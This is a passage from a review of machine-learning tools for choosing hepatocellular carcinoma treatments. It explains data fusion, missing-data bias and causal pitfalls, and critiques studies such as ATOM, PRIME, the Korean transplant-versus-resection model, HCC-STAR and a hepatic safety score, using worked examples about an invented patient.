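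The studies described here provide little evidence of this kind. Sarfati and colleagues had no repeated independent outlines and say they could not measure how differences between outlines would affect their predictions. They expect the effect to be greatest in small tumours. In the studies by Dana and by Rodriguez, a second physician corrected the first one's outline. This may improve the border, but it produces a single agreed outline, which cannot be used to estimate how much two independent ones would differ.

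A hospital could run a more direct test on the invented patient by outlining his tumours twice and comparing the two predictions. If the predicted chance of a TACE response changes from 35% to 60%, the board should not rely on either number. Averaging several outlines reduces random disagreement, but it does not help when every reader includes the same scar in the outline or works from the same mistimed scan.

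Harmonisation adjusts image features for differences between scanners or hospitals. A simple version subtracts each hospital's average for a feature from its patients' values. If one hospital has an average entropy of 4.6 because its images are noisier, and another has an average of 4.0, this removes the gap of 0.6. But if the first hospital also treats more mixed tumours, the adjustment removes that real difference too. The method needs scans from enough patients at each hospital to estimate the averages, so it cannot correct the first scan from a new hospital.

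The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative specifies how software should calculate features such as entropy, so that two programs given the same image, outline and settings produce the same value. Only two of the seven studies in the TACE review reported following this standard. The standard also does not correct for differences between scanners, which can produce different images of the same tumour.

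## Combining scans with blood tests and history

A CT scan shows the hypothetical patient's two tumours, but not his albumin, his AFP or the reason he is tired. Software that uses all of this information has to combine it into one prediction, which researchers call fusion. It can join the data before making a prediction, learn a shared representation of the scan and the record, or average separate predictions from each. The choice affects which patterns the model can learn and what happens when a blood test is missing.

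### Three forms of fusion

Early fusion puts the image features and clinical values in one list and passes the list to a single model. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get the log-odds, and converts them into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose such a model predicts survival one year after TACE from albumin, AFP and the entropy of the larger tumour, with these invented weights:

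log-odds = −0.4 + 0.10 × albumin − 0.40 × log₁₀(AFP) − 0.20 × entropy

The invented patient has an albumin of 34 g/L, an AFP of 300 ng/mL and an assumed entropy of 4.5 bits. The log-odds are therefore −0.4 + 3.40 − 0.99 − 0.90 = 1.11, which gives a 75% chance of surviving the year.

Early fusion is easy to inspect. However, a scan may contribute a thousand features and the patient record only twenty, so researchers usually cut the number of features first to limit chance correlations. In this simple version, each input also affects the prediction separately, so an extra 5 g/L of albumin adds 0.5 to the log-odds whatever the scan shows.

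A neural network can instead learn a shared representation. It turns each input, such as a small patch of the scan or one blood test, into a list of numbers called a token. In a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, the tokens then exchange information through attention. The network calculates a relevance score sᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

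aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The updated token i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all j, where aᵢⱼ is the weight token i gives to token j and vⱼ is the information token j contributes. If the albumin token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three patches of the scan, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of its new content comes from the first patch. The network can therefore learn that a certain texture matters more when albumin is low, but it needs data from many patients to learn such combinations reliably.

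Late fusion runs one model on the scan and another on the clinical data, then combines their predictions:

p = w × p(image) + (1 − w) × p(clinical)

If the scan prediction has a weight of w = 0.6 and the record prediction has a weight of 0.4, predictions of 70% and 50% combine to give 62%. Researchers can set w themselves or train another model to combine the predictions. A tumor board can see when the scan and the blood tests conflict. But late fusion cannot connect a particular texture on the scan with low albumin, because each model has already reduced its data to a single number.

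### When a test is missing

Suppose the laboratory loses the invented patient's albumin sample. A late-fusion system could use the scan alone, but the early-fusion formula requires an albumin value. Many programs substitute the median from other patients. If that median is 39 g/L, the substitution raises his predicted survival from 75% to 83% without any change in his health.

*A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* found signs of this problem in 409 older patients at a hospital in York. Albumin was the test most often missing, with no result for 96 patients. The researchers filled each gap with the median for the patient's age and sex, which gave more plausible values for patients who survived than for those who died.

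Some test results are missing because a sample was lost, but most are missing because nobody ordered the test, and physicians order tests for a reason. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a family doctor who does not measure cholesterol because the patient seems at low risk. It also cites a study in which the timing of many common blood tests predicted death within three years better than their results did.

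A missing test result can suggest either a normal or an abnormal value. According to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a missing inflammation test in a patient without fever probably means the result would have been normal. A missing antibody test for shingles may mean the result would have been abnormal, because the physician could already see the rash.

Researchers can add a missingness indicator to a model, an input that is 1 if a test is missing and 0 if it is present. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested a similar input in a hospital early-warning model that used age and vital signs. Adding whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found that indicators in intensive care predicted death best for the tests that were missing most often.

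In liver cancer, the portal pressure gradient could act in the same way. If a hospital measures it mainly in patients whom surgeons are considering for resection, its presence in the record means that someone thought the patient might tolerate an operation. A model could learn to predict longer survival from that alone. Its prediction would then repeat a colleague's earlier opinion, which the board could mistake for new evidence. The presence of a measurement would also become misleading if the hospital began measuring the gradient in everyone.

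### SELECTION and ATOM

*A deep learning model for personalized intra-arterial therapy planning* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a transformer to help choose between TACE and hepatic arterial infusion chemotherapy (HAIC). In HAIC, physicians infuse chemotherapy through a catheter into the liver's artery without deliberately blocking it. HAIC is common in China, but most Western guidelines do not recommend it.

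Their transformer, SELECTION, combines CT images with clinical data such as blood results and tumour stage. Software first outlines the liver and tumours; in the study, two senior reviewers corrected these outlines. SELECTION then analyses one arterial and one portal venous slice, each from where the tumour area is largest. The invented patient's smaller tumour might not appear in either slice.

Lin and colleagues reviewed 4,773 patients at 12 Chinese hospitals and included 1,725, of whom 816 had TACE and 909 had HAIC. In the TACE group, 314 patients also received targeted drugs or immunotherapy, as did 443 in the HAIC group. The researchers trained a separate SELECTION model for each of the four plans. The models for TACE alone and HAIC alone predict tumour response, while the two for combination treatment predict survival at one year. Three hospitals supplied 1,448 patients for training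 and internal validation, and the other nine supplied 277 for external validation.

The invented patient would be unusual in this group. Only 35 of the 1,725 patients had a largest tumour under 5 cm. His cirrhosis comes from steatotic liver disease, whereas 94% of the group had hepatitis B.

A second program, ATOM, turns the four scores into advice. It first considers TACE and HAIC, and may advise against both. It then considers whether to add drugs. For each plan, it classes patients as high-risk if their score is below the median in the training data for that plan's model. The medians were 0.40 for TACE and 0.34 for HAIC, so a patient who scored 0.38 for TACE and 0.35 for HAIC would be high-risk for TACE and low-risk for HAIC, despite the higher TACE score.

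One reason to use separate cut-offs is that scores from separately trained models may not share a scale. The median score was higher for TACE than for HAIC, even though fewer patients responded to TACE (25% compared with 34%). But a median cut-off only shows how a patient's score compares with the scores of others who had the same treatment, not which treatment the patient is more likely to respond to.

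At the outside hospitals, the AUROC was 0.76 for response to TACE and 0.81 for response to HAIC. For one-year survival, it was 0.74 with TACE plus drugs and 0.75 with HAIC plus drugs. Patients whose treatment matched ATOM's advice also did better:

| Treatment received | Outcome | Advice matched | Advice differed | Advice against arterial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACE | Response | 30 of 89 (34%) | 6 of 59 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
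| HAIC | Response | 34 of 49 (69%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| TACE plus drugs | Alive at one year | 15 of 18 (83%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 0 of 5 |
| HAIC plus drugs | Alive at one year | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9 of 31 (29%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Outcomes differed statistically significantly between patients whose treatment matched ATOM's recommendation and those whose treatment did not, in every group except HAIC plus drugs. This does not prove that following the recommendations helped, because ATOM recommended each treatment for patients it predicted would do well on it.

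The last column shows 24 patients who had HAIC although ATOM advised against arterial treatment. Nine of them (38%) responded, a slightly higher rate than among patients who had TACE on ATOM's advice. One possible explanation is that ATOM's cut-off, which came from the three development hospitals, was too strict for the outside hospitals, where more patients responded to HAIC (52%, compared with 32% at the development hospitals).

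Lin and colleagues also mapped the parts of the images that influenced SELECTION. These were mostly the tumour and nearby liver, but in noisier scans they tended to be at the edge of the liver. The researchers suspect the model was compensating for poor image quality. It could also have been using signs of the scanner settings, and researchers cannot tell from the maps which explanation is right.

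ATOM's developers said it needed thorough prospective validation. In their 2026 review, Lei and colleagues list it alongside another deep learning model, which predicts progression to help choose between TACE and HAIC. Several fusion systems newer than ATOM focus on immunotherapy. They use more of the scan than SELECTION does, but they predict outcomes without recommending a treatment.

### Predicting survival with immunotherapy

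Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal fusion system predicting survival benefits of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, studied 859 patients with unresectable HCC at four hospitals in Anhui province, China. All received an immune checkpoint inhibitor with a targeted drug. The researchers developed the system using data from 650 patients at one hospital and tested it on 209 patients from the other three.

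The system's three neural networks analyse the whole liver in three dimensions, using three contrast phases, and each produces a risk score. A random survival forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, merges these scores into one. A second forest combines this image score with clinical variables, including AFP, liver function, tumour size and invasion of the portal vein.

In the external test, the C-index for survival was 0.67 with clinical variables, 0.69 with images and 0.74 with both. For time to progression or death, the figures were 0.65, 0.66 and 0.69. The combined model was significantly better than either alone on both outcomes. The image and clinical scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.33 for survival), which helps explain why combining them improved predictions.

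The gain from adding images may be smaller in practice. Xu and colleagues compared many network designs and report that the combination they chose performed best in both the validation and external test groups. If the external results influenced their choice, the reported 0.74 is too high. Two of the three test hospitals are also in the same city as the development hospital.

Xu and colleagues included only patients who completed at least two cycles of treatment and had a follow-up scan within two months, so their data leave out people who died or became too ill soon after starting. The invented patient's board must decide before anyone knows whether he will get that far, so the model could give him too favourable a prognosis. The study also excluded patients with incomplete clinical data, so its results do not show how well the system works when tests are missing.

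### Separate predictions for response and survival

A tumour can shrink while the liver fails or new tumours grow, so a response on the scan does not guarantee a longer life. In *Multimodal Modeling Distinguishes Treatment Response from Overall Survival in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore built one model, PRIME-R, to predict response at three months and another, PRIME-S, to predict survival. Their 246 patients had TACE, HAIC or both, together with immunotherapy and targeted drugs. One hospital in Jinan supplied 113 patients for development and internal testing, and another supplied 133 for external validation.

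Both models use late fusion. PRIME-R passes the clinical and image predictions to a logistic regression, while PRIME-S combines them by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that the data support better. Lu and colleagues also tried early fusion, but it performed worse. They filled missing clinical values with the median and dropped any variable missing in more than 30% of patients.

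The response and survival models relied on different information. The researchers ranked the variables using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The tumour's maximum diameter had the most influence on predicted response. For survival, the strongest variables were the post-treatment change in monocytes (a type of white blood cell), hepatitis B and ALBI grade. Image features were less important for survival.

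This difference matters when a patient's two predictions disagree. Lu and colleagues suggest that a patient who is likely to respond to treatment but has poor expected survival may need closer monitoring and early care to protect the liver. For a patient who is unlikely to respond but has good expected survival, they suggest that keeping the disease stable may be a better goal than trying aggressively to shrink the tumour. They present these as ideas for future studies.

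In external validation, PRIME-R had an AUROC of 0.85 and PRIME-S had a C-index of 0.72. Patients PRIME-S classified as high-risk died at about 3.3 times the rate of the others. But the strongest variable in PRIME-S is the change in monocytes one month after treatment, so the invented patient's board could not use this version to choose his first treatment.

Its predicted probabilities are also less impressive than its ranking. Lu and colleagues report an integrated Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 that would come from giving every patient a 50% chance at every date. This score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over patients and time, so lower is better.

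### What the scan adds

A tumour board already has blood tests and a medical history, so it needs to know how much adding the scan improves a prediction. *Radiomics for Predicting the Efficacy of Immunotherapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a systematic review, instead reports how much adding clinical factors improves image models. In studies of immunotherapy with targeted drugs, the addition raised the external C-index for survival from 0.63–0.69 to 0.67–0.74. This does not show how well the clinical factors alone would have predicted survival.

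Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer‐Based Multitask Framework Integrating Habitat and Deep Learning*, tested all three versions in 832 patients who received immunotherapy. Their network, ECOS-Net, uses attention to combine image measurements from subregions of the tumour with features that a neural network extracts from three perpendicular slices. The researchers then add predictions from a clinical model. ECOS-Net predicts survival and early disease control, meaning no progression on the first follow-up scan.

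The table gives results from outside hospitals. It uses the C-index for survival with immunotherapy and AUROC for the other outcomes. Lin and colleagues built two clinical models, and the table uses the better one for each treatment.

| Study and outcome | Patients | Clinical only | Image only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: response to TACE | 188 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Lin and colleagues: response to HAIC | 89 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
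| Lin and colleagues: one-year survival, TACE plus drugs | 61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Lin and colleagues: one-year survival, HAIC plus drugs | 46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues: response to TACE | 189 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Xu and colleagues: survival with immunotherapy | 209 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Lu and colleagues: response to combined treatment | 133 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Fu and colleagues: early disease control | 180 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
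| Fu and colleagues: survival with immunotherapy | 180 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The combined model beats the clinical one in every row, by 0.01 to 0.22. The smallest gain is for HAIC plus drugs, where the test group had only 46 patients. In Lin and colleagues' two combination groups, SELECTION was not significantly better than the stronger clinical model. The scan therefore seems to add information about tumour response, but how much it helps predict survival varies more.

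Some of the gains probably reflect weak clinical models. Fu and colleagues' clinical model for disease control uses only cirrhosis, tumour diameter and the number of tumours. Their clinical model for survival adds age, body mass index and a liver enzyme but drops the number of tumours. Neither model includes albumin, bilirubin or ALBI.

Their ALBI values also look wrong. The median is −1.2, which is in the worst grade, grade 3, yet 74% of the patients were in Child-Pugh class A. Using natural logarithms instead of base-10 ones could explain the discrepancy. A patient with a bilirubin of 17 µmol/L and an albumin of 37 g/L has an ALBI score of −2.33, but the natural logarithm would make it −1.28. If the researchers made this mistake, it may have led them to leave out a useful measure of liver function, which would make the scan's contribution look larger.

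"Clinical only" can also be misleading, because tumour diameter and number come from a radiologist's reading of the scan. Fu and colleagues' comparison therefore shows what the software adds to those simple measurements. In PRIME-R, the most influential image feature was maximum diameter, which a radiologist can measure without AI. Part of the rise from 0.70 to 0.85 may come from tumour size rather than subtle texture.

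The result from Chen and colleagues raises a different question, because two weak models became a much stronger one when combined. For two unrelated scores that follow bell curves of equal width in responders and non-responders, the best expected AUROC from adding them is:

Φ(√(z₁² + z₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and each z is the value at which Φ equals that model's AUROC. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a z of 0.385, so the combined AUROC should be about 0.71. A result of 0.80 is possible if the meaning of an image feature depends strongly on the clinical data, and a neural network can learn such interactions. Chance or tuning on the test data could also explain part of the result. SELECTION's result for TACE is also higher than the formula predicts (0.76 rather than 0.68).

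A fairer test would fix a good clinical model in advance, add the image features and compare the two models on new patients. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* did only part of this, in 276 patients. Its models predicted liver failure after resection with an AUROC of 0.71 from clinical data, 0.79 from MRI features and 0.82 from both. But the researchers chose the clinical variables again for the combined model, so adding the MRI features was not the only change, and they did not test the models externally.

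### Why a higher AUROC may change no decision

Even a real improvement in AUROC may not affect treatment. Suppose a board offers TACE when the predicted chance of response is at least 30%, and four invented patients have these predictions:

| Patient | Responds to TACE | Clinical model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| B | Yes | 50% | 60% |
| C | No | 60% | 50% |
| D | No | 20% | 20% |

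There are four pairs of one responder and one non-responder. The clinical model ranks three of them correctly but wrongly puts C above B, so its AUROC is 0.75. The combined model ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. But both models put A, B and C above 30% and D below it, so the board would treat the same three patients with either model.

Decision-curve analysis, which Lu and Fu both report, takes the threshold into account. It calculates net benefit:

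net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients above the threshold who respond, FP is the number above it who do not, n is the total number of patients, and t is the threshold. Both models in the example have a net benefit of 2/4 − (1/4) × (0.3/0.7), or 0.39. The calculation counts every response to TACE as a success, even if the patient would have done equally well on drugs.

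For the invented patient, adding the scan might raise the predicted chance of a response to TACE from 55% to 65%. TACE is already his default treatment, so the increase would probably not change the plan. Researchers could make their results more useful to a tumor board by reporting how many patients cross a treatment threshold when the model includes the scan, and what happened to those patients.

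## Turning predictions into a treatment recommendation

If a hypothetical patient has a 65% chance of responding to TACE, that is a reason to choose it only if he would do worse with the alternatives. To recommend a treatment, software needs to estimate the treatment effect, which is the difference between his expected outcomes under two options.

A patient with a 68% chance of surviving three years after a transplant and a 60% chance after resection would gain eight percentage points from the transplant. Each patient's record shows the outcome of only one of the two treatments, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. The published HCC tools are weakest at this step.

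### One model or two

The simplest method, called a T-learner, uses one model per treatment. Researchers train one model on patients who had a resection and another on patients who had a transplant, run both on the new patient, and subtract one predicted risk from the other. Each model can use different predictors, but each also makes its own errors, and subtraction does not cancel them. Calibration therefore matters more than it does for a single prognosis. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 30% with either operation, but the resection model overstates every risk by a fifth. It predicts 36%, so the program recommends a transplant. The resection model's AUROC would not reveal the error, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

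The alternative, an S-learner, is one model trained on all patients, with the treatment as an extra input. To compare treatments, the program runs the model twice and changes only that input. In a plain logistic regression, the treatment adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, so the same treatment always has the better predicted outcome. The recommendation can differ between patients only if the model includes interactions, such as treatment multiplied by platelet count. Decision trees can find interactions automatically, but if one treatment is rare in the data, the treatment input adds little to overall accuracy and the trees may rarely split on it. The estimated difference between treatments then shrinks towards zero.

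### What the comparison assumes

Both constructions assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics are comparable, whichever treatment they had. For example, 200 patients might have identical records even though half are robust and half are frail, a difference that surgeons can see but the database does not record. Robust patients have an 80% chance of surviving three years and frail patients have a 50% chance, with or without surgery. Surgeons operate on 80 of the robust patients and 20 of the frail ones. Of the 100 patients who have surgery, 64 + 10 = 74 survive. Of the 100 who do not, 16 + 40 = 56 survive. Surgery therefore appears to raise three-year survival by 18 percentage points, although it has no effect.

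This is confounding by indication, which means that the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. A larger database does not correct this bias. With 200,000 such patients, the confidence interval would be narrower, but the estimate would still be 18 points.

The comparison also requires that patients with each set of characteristics had a real chance of receiving either treatment, an assumption called positivity. If surgeons never perform resections on patients with encephalopathy, the data contain no information about how these patients fare afterward. A model will still predict their outcomes by extrapolating from healthier patients.

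Finally, follow-up has to start at the same point for both treatments, ideally on the day the board decides. A transplant candidate may wait months for a liver. If follow-up starts on the day of the operation, people who died waiting are left out of the transplant group. If it starts at diagnosis but researchers group patients by the operation they later had, the transplant group includes only people who survived the wait. Epidemiologists call that waiting period "immortal time", and counting it toward survival after the later treatment makes that treatment look better than it is.

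### Transplant or resection in Korea

*Machine Learning–Based Selection of Resection vs Transplant and Survival in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the first construction, with a separate model for each operation. The data came from Korea's national cancer registry and covered 3,619 patients who had a resection and 296 who had a transplant between 2008 and 2018. Each model predicted death within three years from 30 variables, which included blood tests, tumour size and tumour number but no imaging biomarkers. The transplant model had an AUROC of 0.82 and the resection model 0.79. In 614 patients from a Seoul hospital, the transplant model's AUROC was 0.75 and the resection model's was 0.80.

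The program recommends the operation with the lower predicted risk. It recommended resection for 221 of the 296 transplant recipients (74.7%) and a transplant for 701 of the 3,619 resection patients (19.4%). Kim and colleagues assessed the models with AUROC, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (an average of the last two). None of these metrics measures calibration, and comparing risks predicted by two separate models depends on it.

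The two groups of patients were very different. The table shows each group's medians, with the range of the middle half of values in brackets, alongside the invented patient's values.

| | Transplant recipients | Resection patients | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin (g/L) | 34 (28–40) | 42 (39–45) | 34 |
| Bilirubin (µmol/L) | 24 (15–43) | 12 (9–17) | 28 |
| Platelets (× 10⁹/L) | 87 (60–127) | 167 (130–212) | 85 |
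| INR | 1.2 (1.1–1.5) | 1.1 (1.0–1.1) | 1.2 |
| Largest tumour (cm) | 2.3 (1.5–3.6) | 3.2 (2.2–5.0) | 4.5 |

His liver resembles a typical transplant recipient's, but his tumour resembles a resection patient's. The resection model's prediction would therefore be based on relatively few patients with livers like his, whom surgeons presumably chose because something else about them was reassuring. The transplant model's prediction would be based mostly on patients with smaller tumours.

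Some recommendations suggest that the models were extrapolating. Thirty patients in the registry data had encephalopathy, and the program favoured resection for 19 of them. Only ten of the 30 had undergone resection, so at least nine of the 19 were transplant recipients. Encephalopathy is a sign that the liver is failing, and most surgeons would not consider removing part of it. The resection model could hardly have learned this from ten examples among 3,619 operations.

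The program also favoured a transplant for 107 patients with invasion of the portal vein, which usually rules one out. A quarter of the patients for whom it favoured a transplant had a tumour of 6 cm or more, although the Milan criteria limit even a single tumour to 5 cm. This may be because transplant teams had already turned most such patients away, leaving few in the transplant model's data. Tumour size was among the strongest predictors in the resection model but not in the transplant model, whose patients mostly had small tumours. A very large tumour would therefore raise the predicted risk of resection much more than that of a transplant.

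### The subgroup with 21 transplants

Kim and colleagues grouped patients by whether each model predicted a high or low risk. Among the 180 patients with a low predicted risk after transplant and a high one after resection, those who had a transplant died at about an eighth of the rate of those who had a resection (hazard ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Among patients with the opposite predictions, those who had a transplant did worse than those who had a resection (hazard ratio 1.69).

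Only 21 of the 180 patients had a transplant. The width of the confidence interval implies that about three of the 21 died, and two more deaths would have moved the hazard ratio to about 0.2. The researchers also trained the models on 70% of the registry patients and then used them to sort all the patients, including that 70%. A model that has partly memorised its training data will tend to sort surviving transplant recipients into the low-risk transplant group and deceased resection patients into the high-risk resection group. Comparing survival between these groups will then show a benefit from transplant even if there is none. The same mechanism would make transplants look harmful in the opposite group.

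The Seoul patients avoid this problem because the models were not trained on their data. The hazard ratios in this group were 0.29 (0.08 to 0.97) and 1.82 (1.01 to 3.28), in the same directions as before. This is the study's best evidence that the predictions help distinguish which patients do better with which operation. However, both intervals come close to 1, and the comparison is still between patients whom physicians had chosen for different operations.

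### The simulated hazard ratio of 0.46

The main result comes from simulating what would have happened if everyone had followed the program's advice. The hazard ratio for death was 0.46 overall, 0.15 among transplant recipients and 0.49 among resection patients.

The last figure is hard to believe. The program recommended resection for 2,918 of the 3,619 patients who had already had one, so its advice would not have changed their treatment. Changing treatment for the other 19% could halve the whole group's death rate only if those patients accounted for about half of all deaths and transplants prevented nearly all of those deaths.

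A likelier explanation is that Kim and colleagues compared a modelled survival curve under the recommended treatment with observed survival under the treatment patients actually received. Any difference between the model and reality then counts as a benefit of the recommendation, even for patients whose treatment stays the same.

The study also excluded patients lost to follow-up within three years, which can distort the estimated risks. Suppose 20 of 100 resection patients die within three years, while another ten survive but stop attending follow-up. Leaving out those ten raises the apparent risk from 20% to 22.2%. Transplant recipients take anti-rejection drugs for life, so they may be more likely to keep attending. If only two of 100 transplant recipients were lost, the same true risk would appear as 20.4%. Standard survival methods avoid most of this bias by counting each patient up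 to their last follow-up.

Three years is also a short time for judging a transplant. In the earlier meta-analyses that Kim and colleagues cite, three-year survival was 69.6% after a transplant and 65.3% after resection, but ten-year survival was 50.0% and 29.8%. Confounding affects these figures too, but the growth in the gap from four percentage points to 20 suggests that a three-year model misses much of a transplant's benefit. The conclusion of *Liver transplantation is the major determinant of ≥10-year survival* (Rezaee-Zavareh, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this.

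### The case for the tool

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and residual confounding remain despite the external validation, and they call for prospective studies. They also say that imaging biomarkers, genomic data and the response to treatment over time could improve the predictions.

They argue that the tool is useful because guidelines disagree about borderline patients and give a board little help with them. They stress that the program estimates only what would happen if both operations were possible, which does not mean a donor is available. A physician could show a patient both estimates when discussing the choice. In Korea, where most donors are living relatives or friends, choosing recipients better could also spare some donors an unnecessary operation.

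The researchers say that following the program might reduce the number of transplants. At the Seoul hospital, the number would fall from 314 to 127. In the registry, however, it would rise from 296 to 776, because 19.4% of the very large resection group is more people than 74.7% of the small transplant group.

In an invited commentary on the study, the transplant surgeons Varvara Kirchner and Timothy Pruett noted that the analysis left out earlier liver treatments, other illnesses, the tumour's position, whether a surgeon could remove it, and whether the patient's heart could withstand a transplant (reported in Targeted Oncology's *Machine Learning Model May Optimize Treatment Selection and Survival in HCC*, 2025). These are among the main reasons for preferring one operation to the other, so leaving them out makes confounding by indication likely. Oncology News' *Machine learning may guide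 liver transplant vs resection decisions in hepatocellular carcinoma* reports a further concern, that the results may not apply where hepatitis B is less common and living donors are scarce. They may therefore not apply to the invented patient, whose cirrhosis comes from steatotic liver disease.

### Why the lower of two predictions is too low

Even with perfect data on every confounder, a program that picks the treatment with the lower predicted risk tends to overstate the benefit of its choice. Suppose a patient's true risk of death is 30% with either treatment. The predicted risk for each treatment is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The program might predict 36% for one treatment and 23% for the other, recommend the second and report a gain of 13 points when the true gain is zero.

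The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. The average of the two predictions is 30% in the long run. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 10 = 14.1 points, and the mean size of a bell-shaped quantity centred on zero is 0.798 times its standard deviation, which here is 11.3 points. The lower prediction therefore averages

30 − 11.3/2 ≈ 24.4%

If researchers compare this 24.4% with the observed 30%, the advice appears to prevent almost one death in five (a hazard ratio of about 0.78), even though the choice of treatment makes no difference.

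The bias grows with the number of options. With three equally good treatments, the lowest prediction averages 21.5%, and with five it averages 18.4%. The bias shrinks if the models tend to make the same errors, because their predictions then move together. It is also smaller when one treatment is clearly better. With true risks of 20% and 40% and errors of the same size as before, the program picks the better treatment 92% of the time. The risk it reports averages 19.5%, while the true risk of the treatments it recommends averages 21.6%. The bias is therefore largest for close decisions, where a board most wants help.

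The bias probably explains only part of the Korean result. For the bias alone to produce a hazard ratio of 0.46 when the true risk is 30%, the prediction errors would need a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the treatment with one set of predictions and judging the choice with outcomes from other patients. In the example, a second model with independent errors would estimate the chosen treatment's risk at 30% on average.

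### HCC-STAR's 51 months

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent gain in survival for HCC-STAR, a language model that reads a patient's notes and ranks treatments. In a hypothetical analysis of patients from 12 Chinese hospitals, median survival was 51 months if everyone received the treatment HCC-STAR recommended, compared with 29 months under BCLC and 32 under the Chinese staging system, CNLC.

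Many patients had not received the treatment in question, so Cui and colleagues used outcomes from patients who had. They describe this as random sampling in their results but as sampling from "clinically similar cases" in their methods. The difference matters because random sampling can make software look better simply for recommending resection more often. Suppose 70% of patients who had a resection and 35% of those who had TACE are alive at three years, mostly because surgeons operated on the healthier ones. With random sampling, a guideline that recommends resection for 30 of every 100 patients and TACE for the rest would have a hypothetical three-year survival of 45.5%. Software that recommends resection for 60 would reach 56%. Recommending resection for everyone would reach 70%, even though it would send people with failing livers to surgery.

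Sampling from similar patients reduces this problem, but only for characteristics in the record. Cui and colleagues point out that physicians often depart from a guideline because of marginal liver function, severe portal hypertension or too little liver left after surgery, and that the notes may not mention the reason. If the invented patient's surgeon rejected resection because of portal hypertension, but the record contains only his platelet count, the analysis could match him with someone whose low platelets had a different cause.

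The survival analyses also left out patients who died around the time of surgery, which removes some of the main harm of operating and so favours any system that recommends more surgery. Cui and colleagues call the estimates "illustrative rather than causal", but they leave this warning out of the abstract and present the 51 months there as support for the system. The result is too weak to show that HCC-STAR's recommendations would lengthen patients' lives.

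### The hepatic safety score

Another simulation concerns drugs for advanced HCC. One of them, bevacizumab, raises the risk of bleeding, which is especially dangerous in patients with varices. In *Machine learning based hepatic safety score predicts decompensation in hepatocellular carcinoma*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a score from blood tests and tumour features to predict which patients had significant portal hypertension. They studied 2,026 people at eight Korean hospitals, training the score on 1,262 and testing it on the other 764, who had received newer drugs.

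The score is useful for prognosis. In the test group, 73% of patients with a high score decompensated within a year, compared with 32% of those with a low score. Han and colleagues chose the cut-off between high and low in that same group, however, which exaggerates the difference. The score's AUROC for decompensation within a year was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for ALBI. The predicted probabilities are less reliable. Han and colleagues describe calibration as good, but the Brier score for portal hypertension was 0.261, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every patient a 50% chance.

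They then simulated a rule that gave atezolizumab with bevacizumab to patients with a low score and lenvatinib, an oral drug that blocks several growth signals, to those with a high score. For the "guided" patients, the hazard of decompensation was 24% lower, that of variceal bleeding 40% lower and that of death 26% lower.

Han and colleagues describe this as reallocating all 764 patients, but judging by the group sizes, they appear to have simply grouped patients by whether the drug they had actually received followed the rule. The 363 guided patients match the 262 with a low score who had received atezolizumab with bevacizumab plus the 101 with a high score who had received lenvatinib. The 301 non-guided patients match the 151 with a low score and 150 with a high score who had received the opposite of what the rule recommended. The remaining 100 had received nivolumab, another immunotherapy.

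If so, the comparison is unfair from the start, because 28% of the guided group had a high score, compared with 50% of the other group. It is possible to estimate how much difference this would make if the drugs had identical effects, by giving every patient the average one-year outcome for his or her score:

| Outcome within a year | Guided, expected | Non-guided, expected | Hazard ratio from case mix alone | Reported hazard ratio |
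|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | 44% | 53% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Variceal bleeding | 14% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Death | 54% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The difference in case mix accounts for nearly all of the reduction in decompensation and over half of the other two reductions. Han and colleagues found similar benefits in a matched group, but they matched patients on tumour features and not on liver function, where the imbalance lies.

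Comparing drugs among patients with similar scores is more informative. Among patients with low scores, those given atezolizumab with bevacizumab lived longer than those given lenvatinib or nivolumab, even after adjustment for tumour features. Among patients with high scores, those given the combination had more variceal bleeding, and survival did not differ significantly between the drugs. This supports caution with bevacizumab when the score is high but does not show that lenvatinib would lengthen those patients' lives. Confounding is still possible, since a physician who knew about a patient's varices might have avoided bevacizumab.

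Han and colleagues also suggest durvalumab with tremelimumab for patients with a high score. They had no validation group treated with that combination, so their data cannot show how it compares. If a physician put the invented patient in stage C because of his tiredness, the score could help identify his bleeding risk, but the physician would need other evidence to choose a safer drug.

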